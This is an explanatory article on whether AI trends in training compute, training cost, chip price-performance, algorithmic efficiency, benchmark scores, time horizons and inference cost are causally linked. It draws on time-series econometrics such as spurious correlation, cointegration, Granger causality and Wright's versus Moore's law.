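# Do trends in AI compute, cost, efficiency and benchmark performance move together?

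## The trends and how each is measured

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train a language model by using computers to adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts large amounts of text well. Further training then teaches it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Running the finished model is called inference. Since about 2010, the computation used for training has grown severalfold each year, mostly because companies have spent more on it. Over the same period, chips have come to provide more computation per dollar, training methods have become more efficient, and models have scored higher on tests and completed longer software tasks. Most of these changes have been roughly exponential. It is an open question whether the trends are independent or some drive the others, and forecasts of AI progress depend on the answer.

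Two organisations publish most of the figures. Epoch AI, a research institute, keeps public databases of models, chips and test scores. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete on their own.

### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. At 5x a year, 1 becomes 5, then 25, then 125. Exponential growth can also be expressed as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2 to the power 12/*d* each year, so doubling every 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year, or about 10x.

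Charts of exponential growth usually use a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and the slope of the line is the growth rate. Analysts estimate the rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the data. A constant proportional error does not affect this estimate. For example, overestimating every model's compute by 50% moves the whole line up without changing its slope. A proportional error that grows or shrinks over time does change the slope.

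### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. If they know how many parameters the model has and how many tokens (word fragments) it was trained on, they multiply the two numbers together and then by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3×10²³ FLOP. Otherwise, they multiply the number of chips by the length of the training run, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed the run achieved. Estimates for recent models are rougher because companies now disclose less.

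The growth rate also depends on which models are included. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found growth of 4.1x a year since 2010 among "notable" models, meaning those that were highly cited, state of the art, historically important or widely used. Among frontier models, defined as the ten largest by training compute at the time of release, growth was 5.3x a year over the whole period and 4.2x a year after a slowdown around 2018. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used exceptional amounts of compute for their time. Including them lowers it to 3.3x. Among the largest language models, growth was about 5x a year from mid-2020, with a 90% interval of 3.1x to 7.3x.

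Epoch AI tested the range of 4x to 5x growth a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. At those rates, the largest model by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, would have used between 1×10²⁵ and 3×10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2×10²⁵ FLOP.

The current version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026), a dashboard of growth rates, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Comparing individual record-breaking runs gives a rate in the lower part of that interval. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3 five years earlier, which works out to a little over 4x a year.

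### Training cost and chips

Training cost usually means the cost of only the final training run. When a company owns its chips, analysts spread the purchase price over the chips' working life, charge the run for its share and add the cost of electricity. This figure excludes failed experiments and salaries, though they are a large part of total development cost. For models such as GPT-4, Epoch AI estimated that research staff made up 29–49% of that total and energy only 2–6%.

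By this measure, costs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) reports a faster rate for the largest models, equivalent to about 2.8x a year, and the 2026 dashboard gives 3.5x. Companies' total computing bills, which include inference, are growing at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute spending is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

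Money buys more computation than it used to because chips improve. To measure this, Epoch AI takes all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides their combined performance by the combined amount buyers paid:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, which allows comparison between chips that work at different numerical precision. Prices are in constant 2025 dollars.

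Popular chips count for more in the average, so it can improve simply because buyers switch to a newer product, which is largely what happened. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and by the last quarter of 2025 two Blackwell chips accounted for almost four-fifths of spending. A straight line through all twelve quarters gives growth of 49% a year, or 1.49x, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Three years with one big change of generation is a short period for estimating a trend. The measure also relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach. Google's and Amazon's own chips look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer, because Epoch AI prices them near what the two companies pay their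 manufacturing partners.

The same sales data show how fast the supply of computation is growing. Nvidia does not regularly break its sales down by chip, so Epoch AI divides the company's revenue among chip types using prices and remarks in earnings reports. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The series covers only new sales, so the stock of chips already in data centres can grow at a different rate.

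### Checking compute against cost

Training compute equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, so their growth factors multiply too. If compute grows 5x a year and cost grows 3.5x, compute per dollar must grow about 1.4x a year (5 ÷ 3.5). The estimate of growth in compute per dollar based on chip sales and prices, rather than training runs, is 1.49x a year.

The agreement is good but loose, since compute growth of 4x to 6x implies a figure anywhere from 1.1x to 1.7x, and the compute series begins in 2020 while the chip series begins in 2023. Cottier and Rahman's lower estimate of cost growth would imply nearly 1.8x, although it dates from 2024. By this calculation, higher spending accounts for nearly four-fifths of the rise in training compute on a logarithmic scale, and cheaper computation accounts for the rest. This is in line with Epoch AI's finding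 that most of the growth since 2010 came from spending.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, multiplies spending growth of 2.6x a year by a 1.35x yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar to get 3.5x more compute a year, less than the 4.5x that Epoch AI then reported. Longer training runs may explain part of the gap. A company that trains on the same chips for six months instead of three doubles the compute of a run without buying more hardware.

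None of this shows what causes the trends. Compute equals spending multiplied by compute per dollar by definition, so any two of the three growth rates determine the third.

### Efficiency and the cost of a given score

Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in ability because developers keep finding better methods. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques as algorithmic progress when they let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures this progress. If last year's result now takes a third of the compute, efficiency has grown 3x. Several estimates are close to 3x a year, including one by Epoch AI that Redwood Research cites, which tracks how well models predict text. Redwood Research guessed a higher rate, about 4.5x, for practical tasks such as software engineering.

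Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It is the computation an older method would have needed for the same result. Annual growth of 5x in training compute and 3x in efficiency makes 15x annual growth in effective compute. Effective compute can't be counted directly the way training compute can, and its value depends on the performance measure and the baseline method.

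Cost at a fixed score is the lowest inference price at which any available model reaches a given result on a given test. Cheaper chips, smaller models, better software and competition between sellers all lower it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that it falls about 13-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. The price of using the best model of the day can rise even as cost at a fixed score falls.

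### Benchmark scores and time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Scores cannot grow exponentially for long, because no model can score above 100%. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off once models can do nearly everything in the set. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Since then, the frontier, which is the highest ECI score of any model so far, has risen 14 points a year. Epoch AI found a rise of 6 points a year among the non-reasoning models released before or alongside the reasoning models.

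Those 14 points are an amount added to the score, not a factor that multiplies it. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, but it could have chosen 30 and 50. The gap would still be 20 points, but GPT-5's score would be two-thirds higher instead of 15% higher. Percentages and doubling times are therefore meaningless for ECI scores, because the scale has no true zero. The ECI frontier has risen linearly, and it can be called "exponential" only indirectly, if some other quantity grows by a constant factor with each point gained.

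METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon by how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take an expert two hours, however long the model takes. Hours have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that a time horizon doubles. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

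METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found a somewhat faster trend, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Over the whole record back to GPT-2, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the human completion times in several ways, and each changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

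### Current rates

In the table, inputs are what developers put into AI, and outputs are what the models can do. The remaining rows are ratios. Two of them relate an input to an output, while chip performance per dollar relates two inputs, compute and money.

| Quantity | Kind | Change per year | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Input | 5x | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
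| Training cost | Input | 3.5x | As of November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of newly sold chips | Input | 2.5x | Since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Chip performance per dollar | Ratio of compute to money | 1.49x | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Ratio of performance to compute | About 3x | As of May 2025 | Redwood Research |
| Cost at a fixed score | Ratio of money to performance | 13x cheaper | As of September 2026 | Epoch AI (September 2026) |
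| ECI frontier | Output | +14 points | Since September 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Time horizon (50% success) | Output | About 10x | Recent models, as of November 2026 | Kinniment and colleagues |

The rows cover different periods, and some rates have changed over time. Growth in newly sold computing power fell by more than half after 2023, while the ECI frontier began to rise more than twice as fast in late 2024.

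## What it means for trends to move together

Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and time horizons have all grown for years, so any two of them show co-movement, meaning they rise together, whatever the reason. Coupling is a stronger relationship, in which a change in one trend's growth rate changes the other's. Co-movement is enough for forecasting as long as nothing disturbs the trends. But predicting how a slowdown in compute spending would affect AI's abilities requires knowing whether the trends are coupled.

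### Five explanations for co-movement

Let x and y be the base-10 logarithms of two quantities in year t, and let u and v be random disturbances. Tenfold annual growth adds 1 to the logarithm each year, and fivefold growth adds about 0.7. ECI scores rise linearly, so they can be used as x or y without taking logarithms.

Two quantities can grow in parallel with no link at all:

x = a + gt + u
y = b + ht + v

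Here g and h are separate growth rates, and u and v are independent. Chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency would be an example if chip engineers and AI researchers made their advances independently. This explanation fails if the two series repeatedly speed up and slow down together.

Other series move together by definition, because analysts compute one from the other. An example is effective compute, whose formula becomes a sum in logarithms:

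log effective compute = log training compute + log algorithmic efficiency

A chart of effective compute against training compute would slope upwards even if efficiency never changed, because the formula for effective compute includes training compute. A less obvious link can also arise when analysts estimate both the compute and the cost of a training run from the number of chips and the hours they ran, since an error in the chip count shifts both estimates in the same direction. No event could break these links, because they come from how the series are built. Ruling out such a link between two series requires checking how analysts built them and showing that the measurements are separate and neither formula contains the other.

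The two quantities may also have a common cause, z:

x = a + αz + u
y = b + βz + v

For example, z could be the money that AI companies raise. They spend some of it on larger training runs and some on researchers who improve algorithms. Compute and efficiency then rise together, even though extra compute alone would not improve efficiency. This explanation would be weaker if investment changed but only compute or only efficiency responded, or if efficiency changed along with compute while investment stayed on trend.

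With one-way causation, x affects y after a delay of k years:

y(t) = b + ht + βx(t − k) + v

The coefficient β is an elasticity, the percentage change in y that follows a one percent change in x. The term ht covers growth in y from all other sources. Training compute (x) could drive time horizons (y) in this way. If β were 0.5 and growth in compute slowed from 5x to 2.5x a year, annual growth in time horizons would be divided by 2^0.5, or about 1.4, so growth of 10x a year would become about 7x. The claim that compute drives time horizons in this way would be wrong if a chip shortage slowed training compute and time horizons kept growing at the old rate, even after allowing for a delay in the effect. Supporters of the claim need to state the length of that delay in advance, because otherwise they can always answer that the effect has yet to arrive.

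Feedback adds a second equation, in which y also affects x:

x(t) = a + gt + γy(t − m) + u

Better models might bring in revenue that pays for more compute, which then improves the models. When the product βγ is below 1, growth in y settles at 1/(1 − βγ) times the rate that one-way causation would give. If both elasticities are 0.5, the logarithm of y rises a third faster. If the product is 1 or more, no constant growth rate satisfies both equations, and growth keeps accelerating. If models improved because of some outside source and spending on compute did not change, that would be evidence against feedback, though compute could still drive performance.

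More than one of these explanations can apply to the same pair of trends. For example, companies might use the same funding to buy compute and pay researchers, while the compute also lets those researchers run more experiments.

### Why correlation is weak evidence

A correlation coefficient measures how closely two series follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to +1. Two series that both grow steadily have a correlation near +1, almost regardless of how they are related. The invented figures below, in log10 units, show why.

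| Year | Growth in A | Level of A | Growth in B | Level of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Over the four years, A grows about 630-fold and B grows 100-fold. The correlation between their levels is 0.99, but the correlation between their growth rates is exactly 0. B grew by 0.6 in one of A's two fast years (1 and 3) and by 0.4 in the other, and it did the same in A's two slow years (2 and 4). Knowing how fast A grew in a given year therefore doesn't help predict how fast B grew. Their levels are highly correlated only because both series went up.

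The zero correlation doesn't prove independence either. With four pairs of growth rates, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a real link could easily go unnoticed.

Statisticians have known about the problem for a century. The classic example, from Yule's *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), compares the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of 0.95. By the ordinary test, the odds against such a result arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule thought the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense", though he imagined an enthusiast explaining it by the progress of science, which had weakened the Church and also reduced mortality.

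The ordinary test fails because it assumes the 46 yearly figures are independent. In a time series, each value is close to the one before, so a few decades of data may contain only one long movement in each direction. Yule illustrated this with two identical waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation is zero over a full cycle, but over a short stretch each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1.

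Yule then checked the argument by drawing numbered playing cards and using the results to build artificial series that had nothing to do with one another. For each type of series, Yule calculated 600 correlations between samples of ten observations:

- When each observation was a fresh draw, the correlations clustered around zero.
- When each observation was the running total of the draws, they spread out much more widely.
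- When the changes from one observation to the next were themselves persistent, so that a rise tended to follow a rise, extreme correlations became the most common. More than a third were above 0.9 or below −0.9.

AI trends are more like the persistent series than like fresh draws, because a quantity that grew quickly last year has usually grown quickly this year.

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often the problem would mislead a researcher. They generated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, with 50 observations in each series. For each pair, they used regression to fit a straight line predicting one series from the other, then tested whether the slope differed from zero. A sound test at the 5% level should find a relationship between unrelated series about 5 times in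 100, but theirs found one 76 times in 100. With five unrelated series as predictors instead of one, they found a relationship 96 times in 100.

When Granger and Newbold ran the regression on the changes from one observation to the next, the false-positive rate for a single predictor dropped to 8%. They also cited a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, in which spending and the money supply explained 99% of the variation in the level of consumption but none of the variation in its changes.

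Phillips proved in 1986 that the test statistics in such regressions grow without limit as the number of observations rises, so a false relationship looks more certain in a longer series (Giles 2015). Most AI series also have a built-in upward trend, which Granger and Newbold's random walks lacked, and this pushes the correlation between their levels still closer to 1.

A common warning sign of a spurious regression is that the data stay above the fitted line for several periods, then below it for several more. The Durbin-Watson statistic, which detects this pattern, is near 2 when neighbouring errors around the line are unrelated and near 0 when they are almost the same. In Granger and Newbold's simulations with one predictor, it averaged 0.32 for regressions on levels and 2.00 for regressions on changes. They concluded that a good fit with a low Durbin-Watson value does not indicate a true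 relationship.

### Differencing, cointegration and Granger causality

Standard regression methods work for stationary series, which Econlib's *Clive W. J. Granger* describes as varying randomly around a constant average or a fixed trend. Random walks are nonstationary because they have no such average or trend to return to. Econometricians have developed several ways to handle them.

Differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous period. For a series in logarithms, the differences are growth rates. A regression on differences tests whether y grows unusually fast when x does, which addresses coupling much more directly than comparing levels. If the growth rates are stationary, ordinary significance tests are valid again.

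However, differencing discards information about the long run. *Statistical Methods for Economic Time Series*, the Nobel Prize organisation's account of the work behind the 2003 economics prize, explains that a model built only on differences can capture short-run movements but reveals less about how the levels relate. If AI abilities depended on the total compute available and responded gradually over three years, a regression of this year's growth in ability on this year's growth in compute would miss most of the effect.

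Differencing also magnifies measurement error. If estimates of training compute are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, each is off by about 0.18 in log10 units, and the difference between two of them is off by about 0.25. Frontier compute grows by 0.7 a year in the same units, so the error is more than a third of a year's growth. Errors of this size in the explanatory variable pull the estimated effect towards zero, so a weak relationship between growth rates could mean that the link is weak or that the data are poor. Granger and Newbold did not think differencing was right for every case, and advised researchers to build models of both levels and changes and interpret the results together.

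Cointegration is a way to study the long-run relationship directly. Two nonstationary series are cointegrated if some combination of them is stationary. In the simplest case, the gap

y − βx

keeps returning to the same value even though x and y each wander without limit. The Nobel account gives the example of exchange rates and prices. The yen-dollar exchange rate can depart from the ratio of Japanese to American prices for years, but economic theory predicts that it will eventually move back, because otherwise the same goods would cost far more in one country than in the other. An error-correction model estimates how quickly the gap closes:

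change in y = −λ × (last period's gap − its normal value) + short-run effects

If λ is 0.3, y corrects 30% of any departure in each period. In 1987, Engle and Granger introduced a test for cointegration and a method for estimating such models.

Finding cointegration would be good evidence that two AI trends have a lasting link, but it would not identify the cause. Two series that both follow investment can be cointegrated even if neither affects the other. Unrelated series can also appear cointegrated if each varies around its own fixed straight line, because some combination of the two will cancel the lines and leave a stationary remainder. Researchers therefore have to establish first that each series wanders rather than fluctuating around a fixed trend, which is very hard with a record as short as the twelve quarters in Epoch AI's chip-price series.

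Granger causality concerns timing. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. The test fits an equation such as

y(t) = c + α₁y(t − 1) + α₂y(t − 2) + β₁x(t − 1) + β₂x(t − 2) + error

and asks whether β₁ and β₂ are both zero. The researcher then swaps x and y to test the opposite direction. If each series helps to predict the other, the result is consistent with feedback.

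EViews' *Granger Causality*, part of the manual for a statistics program, says the test measures "precedence and information content" and warns that it does not by itself indicate causality in the ordinary sense. For example, companies order chips because they expect better models to make the chips worth buying. Chip purchases would then come first and help to predict model performance, even if the improvement came from researchers' ideas. A common cause that affects x sooner than y would give the same result.

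All three methods also need growth to vary. If compute grew by exactly 5x every year, its differences would be constant, leaving no variation to compare with another series. Its past values would add nothing to a forecast that already allowed for a steady trend. The most useful periods are those when something disrupts one trend, as may have happened when the ECI frontier began to rise faster in 2024.

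### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers who study the cost of manufactured goods have faced the same problem for decades. They have two well-known laws, each of which fits the historical data. In its general form, Moore's law is the claim that the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Wright's law, which the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, relates cost to cumulative production X, the total number of units ever made:

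cost = B × X^(−w)

The usual explanation for Wright's law is learning by doing, meaning that workers and managers find better methods as they make more of a product. If Wright's law describes the cause of falling costs, a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them. If Moore's law does, buying more has no effect on the price, and the government can only wait for it to fall.

In 1979 Sahal showed that the laws give the same curve when production grows exponentially. Let cumulative production be

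X = A × e^(gt)

Taking natural logarithms and solving for time gives t = (ln X − ln A)/g. Moore's law in logarithms is ln cost = ln B − mt. Substituting for t gives

ln cost = constant − (m/g) × ln X

which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Suppose a product's cost falls 10% a year for reasons unrelated to production, while cumulative production happens to grow 20% a year. Production doubles every 3.8 years, and over 3.8 years cost falls by a third. An analyst who plotted cost against production would find a neat learning curve, with a one-third saving for every doubling, although production had no effect at all.

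In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the laws using data on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The records covered 10 to 39 years. For each technology, they fitted each law to the data available by a past date and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. They repeated this for every possible starting date and horizon.

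Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate, and the differences between laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Forecasts ten years ahead were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, whichever law the researchers used. They also tested Sahal's explanation by comparing each technology's measured w with its m/g. The two agreed closely, because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

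Nagy and colleagues tested an equation that included both time and cumulative production, but dropped it from their comparison because it made erratic forecasts despite fitting past data well. When two explanatory variables rise almost in step (collinearity), a regression can attribute nearly all of the effect to either one and fit the past about equally well. Small changes in the data can then change the estimates greatly. Time and training compute are similarly collinear. The researchers concluded that separating Wright's law from Moore's would take enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database contained none. If growth in solar panel production suddenly sped up, for example, costs should fall faster under Wright's law but at the old rate under Moore's.

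Later work did not settle whether Wright's law or Moore's law predicts progress better. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress? (2017)* found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* favours Moore's law because performance in the 28 areas of technology it covers had a strong exponential relationship with time and only a weak one with the number of patents. The study suggests that production experience may matter more for a single design made in one factory, and that time is the better predictor when designs keep changing. AI developers change their designs constantly, so on this view AI would fit Moore's law better. However, patents are a poor measure of production experience, so their weak relationship with performance is not much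 evidence against Wright's law.

### Wartime production as a natural experiment

Another problem, besides collinearity, is that falling costs can increase production by lowering prices, which leads customers to buy more. This effect alone could produce a correlation between production and cost. Suppose experience has no effect on cost, cost falls 5% a year by itself, demand would grow 5% a year at constant prices, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%. Production then grows about 10% a year. A regression of cost on cumulative production would give an elasticity of −0.5, which looks like a 29% saving for every doubling of experience.

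*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) works around both problems by using data from the Second World War to estimate the effect of production on cost. The American government bought weapons because the armed forces needed them, and price was a secondary concern. A War Department review board wrote that in war "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and production later levelled off and fell, so production, experience and time followed different paths. In the paper's three datasets, the correlation between experience and time ranged from 0.59 to 0.86, which is still high but below the values above 0.9 found in peacetime studies of the chemical industry.

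Ford, for example, began producing one of its armoured cars in May 1943. Production peaked at 400 a month in September and dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Economies of scale can't explain this, because they should have reversed when output fell. Either accumulated experience or the passage of time could explain it, so the researchers needed many products with different production histories to separate the two.

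They regressed the monthly change in log cost on the monthly change in log experience, plus a constant:

change in log cost = α + β × change in log experience + error

The constant α is the rate at which cost would change with no growth in experience, so it represents Moore's law, while β represents Wright's. For products with cost data at only two dates, the researchers used an equivalent method. The table shows their estimates of β as the saving from a doubling of experience.

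| Measure of cost | Data | Saving per doubling of experience | Share of cost decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 14% | 33% |
| Cost per unit | 523 military products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 7% | 54% |

Lafond and colleagues concluded that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally to the decline in cost. If the split were even, a lasting drop in the growth of cumulative production to half its earlier rate would slow the decline by a quarter. The same drop would slow the decline by half if experience were the whole explanation (Wright's law), and would have no effect if the time trend were (Moore's law).

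The evidence for labour hours is the strongest. It comes from thousands of monthly observations, and the estimates barely changed when the researchers allowed each product its own time trend. With the same change, the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, but its margin of error still included the original estimate. The researchers also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. Across the guesses they considered plausible, the time trend accounted for at most about 70% of the decline.

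Neither half of the split identifies a mechanism. The time trend includes every improvement that would have happened without more production of that item, including advances in other industries. "Experience" includes anything that grew along with production. Research and development expanded quickly during the war and may have inflated both estimates, but the researchers had no monthly data on it.

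AI has had no comparable episode. AI companies base how much compute they buy partly on how quickly they expect their models to improve, whereas the army's need for armoured cars did not depend on how quickly Ford was learning to build them.

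## Falling cost at a fixed score, rising cost at the frontier

AI has had no wartime experiment, but taking one trend apart can still show which pieces it shares with others. The price of having a model do a task is the product of four quantities:

price per task = price of compute × compute per token × tokens per task × markup

The price of compute is what the seller pays per operation, including electricity and the time its chips sit idle. Compute per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, which are the ones the model uses to produce each token. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token. Mixture-of-experts models activate only a small share of their parameters for each token. Tokens per task include any chain of thought. The markup is the price charged divided by the seller's cost, so a markup below 1 means selling at a loss.

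Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10,000 tokens to answer a question, which takes about 2×10¹⁵ operations. If 10¹⁸ operations cost $2 and the user is charged 1.5 times the compute cost, the answer's price is 0.6 cents. A successor with a quarter of the active parameters would cost a quarter as much per token, but if it wrote eight times as many tokens, the answer would cost twice as much.

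| Factor | What changes it | Other trends that share it |
|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | Better chips, fuller use of them | Training compute |
| Compute per token | Model size and design | Algorithmic efficiency, in part |
| Tokens per task | Length of reasoning, number of attempts | Benchmark scores and time horizons |
| Markup | Competition, investors' money | None directly |

A better chip lowers the cost of both training and inference, so it is a common cause of both declines. The link through compute per token is less direct. Developers can improve a small model by training it on far more text than usual, which uses more compute in training to save compute at inference. They can also train it on a larger model's answers (distillation), which makes an existing level of ability cheaper without advancing the frontier. Using more tokens per answer usually raises both its price and its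 quality.

### Epoch AI's estimate of 13x a year

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI measured how fast the cost of reaching a fixed score has fallen since 2023. The results appear in Roodman (2026), *The plunging price of thought*, and a shorter article, Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score and date, it identifies the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reached that score. The resulting cost reflects all four factors, including the expense of long chains of thought.

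| Scores included | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 47% | 13x |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10x |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19x |
| Just after a model first reaches the score | 66% | 75x |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7x |

The differences between these rows must come from the three factors other than chips, because the price of compute is the same for a chess puzzle and a mathematics problem, and for an old score and a new one. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium while its model is the only one at a given level. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a score is often large and uses a lot of reasoning, which leaves plenty of room to cut costs.

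The 13x average therefore depends on how many of the scores are new. In the best-known example, the cost fell much faster than average. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall, or more than 80x a year. On other benchmarks, costs moved in jumps. The cost of reaching a given score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

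### What remains after chips

Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, which accounts for only about a sixth of the 13x fall on a logarithmic scale. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a fall of about 8.7x due to smaller models, better algorithms, fewer tokens and thinner margins combined. Across the 90% interval for chip improvement, this remainder ranges from 7.8x to 9.6x.

That share may be too low, because peak speed is a poor measure of how much inference a chip can do. Over one recent year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x while computing capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If growth in inference per dollar outpaced growth in peak operations per dollar by the same ratio, chips would account for about 2.6x a year and everything else for about 5x.

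Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate competition from technical progress. They collected the lowest token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks what they cost, for April 2024 to November 2025. Multiplying these prices by the number of tokens each model used gave the cost of running a whole benchmark. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, and fitted the equation

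log cost = a + b × logit(score) + c × time + error

where logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which straightens the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow. The coefficient c measures how fast cost changes at a given score.

They then repeated the analysis using only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open models, so none should be able to charge much more than its costs. Finally, they divided the result by 1.43x a year to account for cheaper hardware.

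| Benchmark | All models | 90% interval | Open models | Open models, chips removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 2.4x–11.5x | 4.6x | 3.2x |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x–25.9x | 4.7x | 3.3x |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7x | 0.7x–32x | – | – |

They summarise the first column as a fall of 5x to 10x a year and the last as algorithmic progress of about 3x. "Algorithmic" here covers everything except hardware that makes inference cheaper, including distillation and better training data. Estimates for training are also about 3x, but the same advances did not necessarily produce both.

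The 3x figure also applies only to the most efficient models. Among all open models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 1.2x a year, less than the improvement in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues think this is because many developers have other goals, such as speed or skills that the benchmark does not test.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 8.7x and 3x disappears when both figures are calculated on the same basis. Epoch AI's remainder includes the effect of competition and covers proprietary models. When Gundlach and colleagues include all models and remove only the effect of chips, they get 3.7x for GPQA Diamond and 8.2x for AIME. Their sample also ends before the sharp drops of mid-2026, and their intervals are wide enough that chance could explain part of the remaining gap.

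The choice of method matters at least as much. In an earlier analysis of open models, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues applied two methods to the same price data. A regression across models showed prices falling 3x to 4x a year, while tracking the cheapest model in each score band showed a fall of about 12x a year. Epoch AI's method resembles the second. In the later paper, cost fell 31x a year within the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7x within the lowest, much like the difference Epoch AI found between new and old scores.

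Epoch AI estimated earlier, in 2025, that the price of matching an older model's score was falling by 9x to 900x a year. It tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that matched the score on each of six benchmarks. The 9x figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, a coding test. The 900x figure is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and comes from a line fitted to four models over seven months, from GPT-4o at $7.50 per million tokens to Microsoft's Phi 4 at $0.12. It is so large partly because it extends a seven-month decline to a full year, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines might not last.

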